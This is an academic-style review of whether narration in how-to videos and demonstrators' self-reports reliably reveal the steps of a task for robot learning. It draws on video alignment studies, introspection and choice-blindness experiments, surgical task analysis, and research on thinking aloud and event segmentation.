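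### Where "about 50%" comes from

According to *What You Say Is What You Show*, about 50% of clips from how-to videos don't show what the narrator is describing. The figure comes from *HowTo100M*, in which Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) inspected 400 randomly chosen clips with their captions and found that 51% showed at least one object or action mentioned in the caption.

That criterion is very easy to meet. A caption that reads "put the mug in the drawer" would meet it if the clip showed a mug on a counter. In the other 49% of clips, nothing the caption mentioned was visible, so the share that fail to show the narrated action must be at least that large and is probably much larger. With 400 clips, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way. The clips also came from a collection that isn't all instructional. In a separate check of 100 videos, Miech and colleagues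 classed 71 as instructional, 12 as video diaries and seven as reviews or advertisements.

For the stricter test, *What You Say Is What You Show* had seven crowd workers watch each short clip and say whether it contained an exact demonstration of the actions in the narration. A clip received a label only if at least five agreed. This produced 3,352 positive and 2,916 negative clips from CrossTask and COIN, a similar collection of instructional videos. Positive clips make up 53% of these, but that share isn't an estimate of how often narration describes the visible action, because it leaves out every clip on which the raters split four to three. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the remaining cases are clear, since seven people tossing coins would reach five-to-two agreement or better 45% of the time.

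The researchers used these clips to test several automatic detectors. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive clip above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| most of the objects mentioned are visible | 52.5 |
| the words alone | 63.2 |
| the network of Han and colleagues, adapted | 69.7 |
| *What You Say Is What You Show* | 76.2 |

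The first row shows that passing the looser test is weak evidence of passing the stricter one. The detector in that row checks whether a clip contains at least 60% of the objects in the narration, which is close to what Miech and colleagues looked for. It does hardly better than guessing. This may be partly because it fails to recognise some objects, but a cook's ingredients also tend to stay on the counter whatever she is talking about, so seeing them reveals little about what she is doing.

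### How many sentences can a learner use?

Han and colleagues looked for a match anywhere in the video for each whole sentence, rather than each subtitle line. They annotated 80 videos, about ten hours of footage, from the part of HowTo100M that deals mainly with food. Only 30% of the sentences had a match. Half of these, or 15% of all sentences, were well aligned without correction.

The paper reports that people examined 49,000 sentences and aligned 13,000 of them. But it also reports an average of 61 sentences per video, 17 of them alignable, which comes to about 4,900 and 1,400 for 80 videos. The reported totals are probably ten times too high. Correcting them hardly changes the percentages, but it means they come from far fewer sentences than the paper suggests.

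Han and colleagues conclude that demonstrators describe their actions as they perform them only 15% of the time. This figure is a share of sentences rather than of time, and it may be too high, because a sentence can match what is on screen without describing an action. For example, a demonstrator might say "Look at these fresh tomatoes" just as the tomatoes appear.

We can also count how often a visible step has a matching sentence. This matters more for finding boundaries, since a cook who names all her steps and chats in between would have a low share of matching sentences, but the learner would lose nothing. The training data for *What You Say Is What You Show* allow a rough estimate. Of about 420,000 short clips showing a step that annotators had marked, software judged the words in about 115,000 (27%) to be close in meaning to the name of the step.

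This 27% probably understates how many steps people name, because a step can run through many clips but only needs to be named once, and a remark made a few seconds early counts as missing. But the raters agreed with only 76% of the matches the software found. The estimate is therefore consistent with cooks naming many steps a little early or late and never naming many others.

### What realignment can repair

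Realignment means moving a sentence from the time when someone said it to the time when the video shows what it describes. Han and colleagues did this with two neural networks. One processes the video and all the sentences together, and the other processes the video and the sentences separately, then compares them. Each network predicts a time for every sentence, and the sentence moves there only if the two predictions overlap. The method also ranks the sentences by how well they match the video and treats the lowest-ranked ones as having no match. In the most accurate version, these are the bottom half.

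On the alignable sentences from the 80 videos, the best version picked a moment inside the correct stretch for 49% of sentences. An earlier network that processed only about three seconds of video at a time did so for 31%. More context helps to choose between moments that look alike, but only up to a point. A version trained on 32-second clips reached 41%, and one trained on 128-second clips did no better than one trained on 64-second clips.

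The repair moves a sentence but gives much less information about how long its step lasts. Each network searches for a window as long as the original, whose length reflects how long the words took to say. The remark "now the mug goes in" lasts one second, so each network would propose a one-second window, perhaps from second 20 to second 21. That window is correct and useful, but the demonstrator is placing the mug from second 18 to second 24, and a learner still has to find both ends of the step.

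In *Multi-Sentence Grounding for Long-term Instructional Video*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) rewrote the narration before aligning it with the video. They made new transcripts for about 370,000 videos and had a language model turn each group of around ten sentences into a few short steps, leaving out small talk. This gave about seven million steps, or 19 per video. Rewriting can fix faults that realignment can't. For example, if a narrator says "and close it", the model can work out from the earlier sentences that "it" is a drawer. A trained network then finds the moment that best fits each step, and the method discards steps that don't fit any moment. It treats the chosen moment as the start of the step and gives every step the same length, so the end of a step in this dataset is not evidence of anything the demonstrator did.

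Speech that is early, late or out of order can therefore be matched to the right actions, at least in principle. Matching out-of-order sentences requires a method that doesn't assume they follow the order of the actions. Han and colleagues ruled out dynamic time warping because it makes this assumption.

Ideally, the learner recognises alternatives and small talk and leaves them out. Moving "you could also hang it on a hook" to the best-fitting moment would attach it to some movement of the mug and teach the learner something false.

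None of these methods can help with the wiping, because there is no sentence about it to move. Li and colleagues' language model can't supply one either, since its only input is the transcript.

### When the video does not match the viewer's kitchen

The words and picture in an instructional video can agree with each other while neither fits the situation of the person or robot trying to learn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, which they call visual context misalignment, in *Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible*. They measured what happens when the objects, surroundings or camera angle in the video differ from what the viewer has in front of her. They did not measure whether narration matches actions.

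In the first of two experiments, 16 people each applied a tourniquet, applied a pressure dressing, made a pinwheel sandwich and made a mug cake. They did each task once with a popular YouTube video and once with a matched video, which the researchers had recorded in the same room, with the same objects and from the viewer's own perspective. With the matched videos, people finished 15.5% faster and experts scored their work 11.1% higher. But the matched videos also followed the printed instructions exactly, while the YouTube videos used somewhat different procedures, and the experts gave higher scores for following the instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing and hearing the right steps.

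The second experiment avoids most of this difficulty. It divided 40 new participants into five groups of eight. One group saw fully matched videos, and each of the other four saw versions with the same narration but one kind of mismatch.

| What differed from the viewer's situation | Quality of the work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| position or state of the objects | −9.8% | +32% |
| surroundings | −7.4% | +24% |
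| camera angle | −6.5% | +40% |
| appearance of the objects | −4.5% | +42% |

Only the first two differences in quality are statistically significant, and none of the differences in time are. Participants' ratings of the videos and of their own work did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers conclude that people don't notice how a mismatch harms their performance, though they acknowledge that eight people per group are too few to show that the ratings were equal.

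The largest loss of quality came from differences in the state of the objects. This may matter for dividing a task because a different starting state can remove a visible step. The tourniquet starts folded in its package in the matched video, as it did for the viewer, but it is already unpacked in the altered video, which therefore doesn't show the unpacking. Similarly, if someone recorded the mug demonstration with the drawer already open, the demonstrator's narration could match every movement and still leave out a step that the next robot needs.

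### A sentence that passes every test

Suppose the woman says "I'm putting the mug in the drawer" between seconds 19 and 21, and all seven raters agree that the clip shows this. They would probably also have agreed if she had said "I'm lowering my hand", so their agreement doesn't show that she thought of placing the mug as a step.

A sentence that fails the test can also be better evidence of how she divides the task. If the mug had been dry, she might have said "I'd normally wipe it, but it's dry". Raters would reject this because the clip shows no wiping, but the learner would learn from it that wiping is a step in her routine and that she skips it when the mug is dry.

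## Can demonstrators accurately report their own steps?

A demonstrator who says of a mug, "I'd normally wipe it, but it's dry," helps a learner only if she knows her own routine. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make the best-known argument against assuming that she does, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They claim that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and actions. In their view, someone explaining why she did something usually picks a cause that sounds plausible, much as she would for a stranger's behaviour, instead of consulting a memory of the process.

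### Two cords and a hint

One of their main examples is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and other objects, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Each time someone found a solution, Maier asked for another. Most people couldn't find the hardest one. After a few minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically then tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds, swung it like a pendulum, took hold of the other cord and caught the first as it came near.

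Maier immediately asked the participants how they had got the idea. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Even the reports that mentioned it are doubtful, because Maier also showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw the useless hint before the real one said the useless hint had helped and denied that the real one had.

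These people were wrong about where their idea came from, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have been wrong about what they did with it, which was to tie on a weight, swing it and catch the cord. To identify a demonstrator's steps, a learner needs to know what the demonstrator did more than where the idea came from.

### Knowing more than an onlooker

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that compares people's accounts of themselves with outsiders' guesses. Women read a file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at her interview, had been in a car accident, and would meet the reader later. The readers judged her in four ways and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect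 their own judgements.

The results are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Judgement | Readers' accounts and outsiders' guesses | Readers' accounts and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that readers and outsiders relied on the same everyday theories. These theories work for judgements of intelligence, because everyone learns what is supposed to be a sign of it, but fail for the other judgements.

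The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. With so few pairs, a measured value of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9. Averaging would also hide any person who knew exactly what had influenced her. The middle column is more convincing because all four of its values are high.

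Nisbett and Wilson draw a useful rule from this experiment. A correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. The woman with the mug could correctly say afterwards that she opened the drawer, put the mug in and closed the drawer, but anyone who knew the task could have guessed that. "I gave it a wipe, it was wet" meets the standard if it is true, because an observer couldn't infer from the name of the task that the mug was wet. Nisbett and Wilson also expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, so a cook describing Monday's cooking on Friday may just give the recipe.

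"Telling More Than We Can Know" allows more use of narration as evidence than its reputation suggests. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, and know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They add that someone may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention. An intended decomposition is a kind of plan, so the demonstrator may well know it even if she can't explain why she adopted it. Nisbett and Wilson also admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. Their experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

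### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

A later experiment raises doubts about whether people always know even what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

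Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when every form of detection is counted, including what they said in an interview afterwards. They didn't notice more often when the two faces looked less alike. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their real choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ordinary ones.

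Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research. The method has a clear advantage over the study of job applicants, because a swap can expose an invented reason in a single person rather than only in a group average.

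Choosing a face takes seconds and nothing depends on it, whereas the woman with the mug has to keep track of what she is doing for half a minute to finish her task. Johansson and colleagues themselves remark that someone who reaches for a bottle of beer seldom ends up holding a glass of milk.

The experiment is still a reason to be careful when interviewing demonstrators. Suppose a model is given a recording of a demonstrator and lists "dry the mug so that it doesn't mark the drawer" as one of her steps. If a researcher asks her to confirm this, she may agree and even explain it, although she wiped the mug absent-mindedly. It would be safer to ask for her own account before showing her any other.

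### Reporting what is in attention

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply to the sceptics with a theory of how people produce reports. Short-term memory holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to, and she can report these directly. Some of them also enter long-term memory, where she may be able to find them later. If she is asked about something she never attended to, she can only infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon think this is why Nisbett and Wilson's participants did so badly.

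They distinguish reports by how much extra work the speaker has to do. The mug example can illustrate this:

| What she says | How she produces it |
|---|---|
| "mug, drawer", under her breath | speaks words that are already in her mind |
| "now I open the drawer" | puts into words an aim that she is attending to |
| "my fingers are closing round the handle" | watches her own hand in order to describe it |
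| "I wiped it so that it wouldn't mark the drawer" | remembers a reason, or works one out |

Normally, "now I open the drawer" belongs in the second row. Nisbett and Wilson's main argument doesn't apply to the sentence because it doesn't explain anything. But the same words could come from the process in the third row. If a researcher has told the demonstrator to describe every movement, she may notice her hand pulling the drawer and report that, as an annotator would. Ericsson and Simon point out that people often don't attend to their own movements and have to observe themselves to describe them.

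The timing of the words can help tell these cases apart. She says "now the mug goes in" about five seconds before she starts to put it in, so she can't be describing a movement she has observed. An early remark makes temporal alignment harder, but it is better evidence of intention than a remark made during the movement.

Even a perfect report of what a demonstrator attended to doesn't show how large her steps were. She may have attended to the drawer because opening it was a step for her, or because it stuck a little during the larger step of putting the mug away.

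Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret Maier's experiment. Everyone who described the solution as having more than one stage remembered the swinging cord, while those who didn't mention it said the solution had come all at once. In their theory, sudden recognition leaves no intermediate stages in memory, so these people had nothing to report. This explains why some people forgot the real hint, but not why others credited the useless one. Nisbett and Wilson's explanation accounts for that mistake better, since a weight on a cord looks like a plausible source for the idea of tying a weight to a cord.

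### Asking later

In this theory, retrospective reports are more fallible because the speaker has to find the information again. If she has just finished a short task, some of the information will still be in short-term memory. Later she has to search long-term memory, where similar occasions get mixed up. A woman who has put away 40 mugs may remember wiping a different mug from the one she is asked about. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing a new item in long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds of processing. The wiping lasts four seconds, so she may have little to remember unless something about it held her attention for longer.

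Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Wilson that shows how a written account can lose information. People learned to sort examples of a concept, wrote down the rule they were using and sorted a test set. A week later they sorted the set again with only their written rule to guide them. Strangers also sorted it using those rules. People's second sorting matched the strangers' more closely than it matched their own first sorting. They had evidently known more than they wrote down, and a week later they had to interpret their own rule much as a stranger would. The differences were modest, however, and all the sortings agreed fairly well.

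The wording of a question also affects whether the answer draws on memory. "How do you put mugs away?" invites the speaker to say how one ought to do it. "What did you do with this mug after you picked it up?" at least asks about an event. Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about particular occasions, and they compare three ways of finding out whether someone used a subgoal:

1. The researcher names the subgoal and asks whether the person used it, and she says yes.
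2. The researcher asks whether she used any subgoals and, if so, which ones, and she names it.
3. The researcher asks only for her thoughts, and she mentions that she was trying to reach it first and then what she did when she had.

Each of these three methods gives stronger evidence than the one before. A demonstrator can answer "yes" to the first question without remembering anything, and even the second question reveals what the researcher hopes to hear. With the third method, she is less likely to name a specific subgoal that fits both the task and her behaviour unless she remembers it. But she may leave out a subgoal she did use, and the researcher won't know.

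People often leave things out when they narrate the kinds of tasks that robots learn. Ericsson and Simon report that people who solve puzzles with their hands say things like "Yep", "Dammit" and "Where was I?" but little about the details of what they are doing. In a 1910 study, people often solved a mechanical puzzle several times and still gave only a limited, general account of the intermediate steps. People also tend to stop talking when a task demands a lot of attention, as many of those guiding the robot arm did in Saran and colleagues' study. So the reports that are most reliable according to this theory are scarce in manual work, and a demonstrator may have been thinking about things she didn't mention.

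### Surgeons who leave out steps

Even experts often leave out critical information about their judgements and decisions when they describe their steps, according to Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods, mostly structured interviews, for drawing out what an expert knows about a task.

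*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured which steps experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure and transcribed what they said. They then interviewed the same experts and three more surgeons to compile a full list of 46 steps, which they compared with the transcripts.

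| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out |
|---|---|---|
| clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Altogether, the experts left out about 60% of the list. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the actions.

Three teachers is a very small sample, and the percentages depend on the list of steps used. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) made a list for the same operation by interviewing six trauma surgeons separately about the equipment, actions, decisions and standards involved. Each surgeon corrected the document based on his or her own interview. The researchers then merged the six documents, had all six surgeons review the result, and used it to make a checklist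 of only 17 steps for grading students. A teacher who mentions ten steps could therefore seem to omit less than half of the operation or more than three quarters, depending on the list. A merged list may also include steps that a particular surgeon never takes, and that surgeon's report would be accurate without them.

The omissions seem to matter to learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to normal teaching or to teaching based on the interviews. They then performed the operation on a model, and graders who didn't know which teaching each person had received scored them against a checklist. The group with interview-based teaching averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the group with normal teaching averaged 15.14. However, the checklist came from the same interviews as the improved lesson, and the instructor who gave that lesson was one of the surgeons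 interviewed, so the comparison favours the group with interview-based teaching.

The researchers compared the list with the surgeons' words, not their movements, so these figures don't account for what a robot could learn from video. A camera may well record an incision that the surgeon doesn't mention. It is much less likely to reveal a decision, such as whether the patient needs the operation at all, and the experts left out decisions most often.

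### Does practice make steps unreportable?

Campbell and colleagues attribute the omissions largely to years of practice, which make knowledge automatic and inaccessible to conscious thought. To explain how, Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which has been translated in advance into instructions the machine can run directly. The compiled program runs faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected. Similarly, a beginner attends to each part of a task, but with practice the parts merge and only the result reaches short-term memory.

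Memory experiments provide some direct evidence that practice can make an intermediate stage disappear from people's reports, at least in a simple task. People used connecting ideas to learn pairs of items. A group that practised ten more times after mastering the list reported fewer of these ideas.

The surgical study doesn't test whether the surgeons left out steps because their skill had become automatic. They might have assumed that the students already knew some of the steps, or shown some steps without describing them. In the interviews, the surgeons described 44% of the steps when they spoke freely and 66% after prompting. If their answers were memories, they could have recalled the additional steps all along and just hadn't thought to mention them, so automatic skill wouldn't explain those omissions. But a surgeon can also answer "How do you decide where to cut?" by reasoning about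 what a competent surgeon would do. That answer may be excellent for teaching even if it doesn't describe how the surgeon decides.

### Was the omitted step intended?

Suppose a surgeon always suctions the airway after inserting the tube and never mentions it. If someone asked why she does it, she could answer at once. By Anscombe's test, she suctions it intentionally, even if she is thinking about something else.

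The surgeon may instead have left out the suctioning because she now divides the operation into larger steps. When she was learning, suctioning was probably a step she had to remember. Now she may do it as part of a single step, such as "get the tube working". A learner that adds a boundary before the suctioning may correctly capture how the operation works and how she learned it, but not how she divides it today.

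The woman with the mug may likewise fail to mention the wiping if she wipes every mug out of habit. She is more likely to remember and mention it if she stopped because she saw a wet rim. A robot may need to learn the wiping in both cases.

Decisions are harder to report. A practised person may check the rim of each mug without noticing. "Wipe it if it's wet" then describes her behaviour accurately, and she would agree with it. The robot needs this rule even though she may never have thought of it during the recording.

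### Finer steps when the task is harder

Even a demonstrator who reports her steps accurately may report different ones on another day. Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory, set out in *What Do People Think They're Doing?* (1987), explains why. Someone can think of the same action as moving her hand, putting a mug in a drawer or tidying the kitchen. According to the theory, people tend to think of what they are doing in the broadest terms that still let them do it successfully. They shift their attention to the details when they run into difficulty and return to the larger aim once the action gets easier.

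In one experiment behind the theory, people drank coffee from either an ordinary cup or a heavy, awkward one, then rated how well various descriptions fitted what they had done. Those with the awkward cup gave relatively high ratings to descriptions of movements, such as lifting the cup to their lips, while those with the ordinary cup leaned more towards descriptions of purposes, such as getting energised. The researchers wrote the descriptions, so the result doesn't show which words the participants would have used themselves.

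If the theory is right, the way a researcher records a task affects the steps people name. When the woman uses her own hands, she puts the mug in the drawer. If she has to steer a robot arm instead, she may think in terms of turning the wrist, moving left a little and lowering the gripper. These may be the steps that guide her, but they reflect the difficulty of the controls as much as the structure of the task. As she gets used to the arm, her steps should become larger. A dataset that combines her first day with her hundredth would then contain accurate reports at two levels of detail.

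When narration becomes more detailed partway through a recording, the demonstrator may be fixing a problem within a step. If she says "put the mug away" and then, a few seconds later, "turn it, a bit more, there", the mug has probably got stuck. A learner that treats each of these finer remarks as a new step will teach the robot to repeat the adjustments with every mug.

### Asking people for their subgoals

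Researchers have no known list of the steps a surgeon or cook intended, so they can't check the reports against one. Correa and colleagues' experiment on small networks, mentioned in the first section, is closer to a controlled test. Participants found their way between places in a network and answered questions about subgoals. The researchers asked directly which location they would set as a subgoal for a given journey. Without using the word "subgoal", the researchers also asked them to plan the journey and choose a location they would visit on the way. A third question was which location they would choose for instant teleportation if they did the task again.

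The indirect questions matter because people may not share the researchers' idea of a subgoal. If someone gives the same location to all three questions, her answer is unlikely to depend on how she understands the word "subgoal". However, all three ask what she would do, so she can answer by thinking about the network, without remembering any journey. Ericsson and Simon regard answers about hypothetical cases as weaker evidence of thought than reports on a particular event.

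This makes the best-fitting rule in the experiment, "choose the states that many shortest routes pass through", difficult to interpret. People may use such states as subgoals when they plan. But these states are also the most plausible answers to a question about subgoals, so Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to name them whether or not they had used them as subgoals. The routes people take can't always show whether they did. If a single bridge connects two halves of a network, everyone who crosses between the halves will use it, including those who never thought of it as a subgoal.

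Correa and colleagues later found a way to observe a decomposition without asking about it. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (2023), participants wrote short programs that produced sequences of actions. The programming language let them group actions into a named routine and call it again, so the division into parts was visible in the program. People tended to prefer short programs and programs with few actions, but they also reused routines more than either preference would predict.

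The groups in such a program are more reliable than an answer to an interview question, because the person has to build them to complete the task. But a language with reusable routines also encourages people to look for reusable parts. Someone who would write an "open drawer" routine once and call it for every mug may not think of opening the drawer as a separate step when she does it by hand.

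## Does asking for narration change the demonstration?

Asking the woman with the mug to narrate could change how she divides the task. In silence, she might pick up the mug, wipe it and put it away without stopping. While narrating, she might wipe the mug, stop, say "now it goes in the drawer" and only then move it. She would be describing that recording accurately, but a learner would get the wrong idea of how she puts mugs away on other days.

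A change caused by asking for narration would be a case of reactivity, which can make people do better or worse, as Double and Birney (2019) explain in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*. Either effect can mislead a learner that is looking for someone's usual steps, because unusually tidy and unusually clumsy performances both differ from how that person normally does the task.

### Thinking aloud, describing and explaining

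*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it in silence. When people only had to say their thoughts aloud, talking made almost no difference to how well they did. The correlation was −0.03, so talking accounted for less than a thousandth of the variation in scores. When they had to describe or explain their thoughts and actions, they did better than the silent group. Talking of any kind tended to make tasks take longer.

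The first result is reassuring, but it may not apply to most narrated demonstrations. "Narrate what you are doing", the instruction Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues considered for their robot, and "say what you are doing" both ask for a description of actions. They are therefore closer to the second group of instructions, which changed performance. A demonstrator may follow them by voicing an aim she already has in mind, which Ericsson and Simon's theory predicts is harmless, or by watching her own hands and describing what they do. "Explain why" is more demanding, because she may have to work out a reason for a movement she would otherwise have made without one.

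The studies also measured how well people did, and two people can do equally well while dividing a task differently. Double and Birney describe memory experiments in which asking people for ratings may have changed how they studied. Participants studied pairs of words and rated how likely they were to remember each pair. When the list mixed related and unrelated pairs, the ratings made people worse at recalling the unrelated ones, but only if they controlled their own study time. The experimenters concluded that the ratings had led people to concentrate on the easy pairs. Other experiments with such ratings found an improvement or no change. A demonstrator also controls her own time, and narrating might lead her to spend more of it on the parts that are easy to talk about.

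An average effect close to zero can also conceal larger effects for some people or tasks. In one experiment that Double and Birney discuss, older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. Younger adults gained nothing, and thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks. Nobody has established why the results differed.

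Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015) point out in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* that most of the tasks Fox and colleagues covered were mental. Their own study used golf putting, with 30 skilled players and 30 beginners. A third of each group thought aloud, another third thought aloud and also explained their thoughts and actions, and the rest putted in silence.

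| | Silent | Thinking aloud | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putts holed out of 30, skilled | 9.4 | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| Putts holed out of 30, beginners | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Words spoken, both groups | | 141 | 385 |
| Remarks on technique, skilled | | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Remarks on technique, beginners | | 1.6 | 8.9 |

The players who talked holed more putts, though the difference was not statistically significant, so there is no sign that talking did harm. But Whitehead and colleagues did not require players to talk during the stroke itself, to avoid interfering with the movement. The experiment therefore supports asking for a remark between steps, but provides little evidence about talking while the hands are busy.

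For a learner, the last row matters more than the scores. Beginners who had to explain themselves made remarks such as "arms bent" more than five times as often as those who only thought aloud. Both groups may have been thinking about their arms, with one mentioning it more often, or having to explain may have made the beginners start thinking about their arms. In the second case, the request to explain would have produced the finer division of the stroke that the narration describes.

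### Do people divide an activity differently when they describe it?

Jeffrey Zacks and Barbara Tversky studied this question by having people watch an activity, which makes boundaries easier to record. In *What's Happening?* (Zacks and Tversky, 1997), 32 students watched videos of activities such as making a bed and assembling a saxophone. They tapped a key whenever one unit ended and another began, then said what had just happened. Each student did this twice, once for the largest meaningful units and once for the smallest.

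If small steps fit inside large ones, the end of a large step should also be the end of a small one. The end of each large step was on average 2.5 seconds from the nearest end of a small step, compared with 5.3 seconds expected by chance. The students therefore saw small steps as nested in large ones. But they all had to describe the steps aloud, which might partly explain the nesting.

Zacks, Tversky and Iyer (2001), in *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events*, asked only some of their viewers to describe the units. Small steps fitted into large ones in both groups, but more closely among the viewers who described them. Familiarity with the activity had a similar but weaker effect. This suggests that people see a hierarchy without being asked to describe it, and that describing it makes it tidier.

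Later experiments have not supported the second part. Kurby and Zacks (2010) report in *Age differences in the perception of hierarchical structure in events* that a 2006 study by Hard and colleagues found no effect of describing on nesting. Kurby and Zacks tested this themselves with 130 younger and older adults, half of whom described each unit after pressing the button. They hoped that describing would help older people divide activities better, but it made no significant difference to the nesting in either age group.

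Talking while watching affected where people put the boundaries. Kurby and Zacks measured how closely each person's boundaries matched those of the whole sample, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fine boundaries, the average score was 0.62 among silent viewers and 0.54 among those who talked. For coarse boundaries, talking raised the younger adults' average from 0.48 to 0.56 but did not raise the older adults'.

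The score for fine boundaries may be lower because the video kept running while people talked, so someone still saying "taking the nails out of the bag" could miss the start of the next small step. The talkers' fine units were also slightly longer, at 15 seconds instead of 12, although this difference falls just short of significance. The higher score for coarse boundaries is harder to interpret. Having to name a large unit may lead people to choose one that has a common name, and other people choose those units too.

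Applying this to demonstrators requires an inference, because Kurby and Zacks's viewers watched someone else's activity and couldn't affect it. A demonstrator who needs more time to talk can delay her next movement until she has finished. Narrating would then add pauses to her demonstration instead of causing missed boundaries, as it did for the viewers. A learner that treats pauses as boundaries, as the iCub robot did, would mark a step wherever she paused to finish a long sentence.

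If the effect on coarse boundaries carries over to demonstrations, a narrated demonstration may also follow the conventional division of the task more closely than a silent one. That would help a robot learn how people in general put mugs away, but it would be less useful for finding out whether this woman treats wiping as a separate step.

### Talking while the hands are busy

The theory of reinvestment predicts a more direct effect on movement. As Whitehead and colleagues explain it, conscious control can break a practised movement back into the parts the performer learned as a beginner. Each part then runs separately, and errors can occur in the gaps between parts.

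If this is right, asking an expert to describe a fluent movement could create real boundaries in it. Her words would then exactly match the gaps in the robot's motion log, and a researcher comparing the two might conclude that the narration had revealed her usual steps. Whitehead and colleagues expected explaining to harm their skilled golfers' putting for this reason. It didn't, but the golfers had stopped talking by the time they swung the putter.

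People partly protect themselves from the disruption of talking by going quiet, as many did while guiding the robot arm in Saran and colleagues' study. A researcher who prompts them whenever they fall silent removes that protection at the most difficult moments. Whitehead and colleagues prompted their golfers after ten seconds of silence, which is harmless between putts but could distract someone threading a needle.

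Talking about something afterwards can make people worse at recognizing it. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the original experiment on this effect, called verbal overshadowing, in which people watched a 30-second video of a bank robbery. The half who then described the robber's face were worse than the others at picking him out of a line-up of eight. The paper reports that a meta-analysis and a large later study confirmed the effect.

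Those replications concern memory for faces, and the evidence on movement is less consistent. In some groups, including fairly skilled players, golfers who described their putting then putted worse, but in other groups they did not. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* argues that the effect occurs only when the material is highly perceptual and people know more about it through perception than they can put into words. But in *Efficacy of Verbally Describing One's Own Body Movement in Motor Skill Acquisition*, people learning to rotate balls in one hand improved more if they described their own movements than if they read aloud.

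Ericsson (2002) also objects that people in overshadowing experiments are told what to describe, whereas people thinking aloud say whatever occurs to them. This is a good defence of thinking aloud, but asking a demonstrator to describe every step resembles the instructions in overshadowing experiments. The risk is greatest when someone records the same task many times and describes it between recordings, because each description might change the next performance. The demonstrator can avoid this by recording all the performances before describing any of them.

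### Showing and doing

People may also change what they do because they are teaching, whether or not they talk. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people deliberately teaching a task with people only performing it. Their Bayesian model of teaching predicted large differences between the two. In two experiments, people changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted when they were teaching.

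The reason is that a performer only needs movements that get the job done, while a teacher needs movements from which someone else can work out what the job is. Suppose the woman holds the wet rim of the mug up to the camera before she wipes it. A learner is considering two explanations, that she wipes only wet mugs and that she wipes every mug, and so far it finds them equally likely. If she is teaching, she might hold up the rim 60% of the time when the wetness is her reason and 10% of the time when it isn't. The probability that she wipes only wet mugs is then

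(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86.

If she is only performing the task, she has no reason to hold the rim up to a camera in either case. If she does it anyway, the learner should leave the probability at about 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the same movement is strong evidence if she is teaching and no evidence if she is only performing the task, so the learner needs information about whether she meant to teach.

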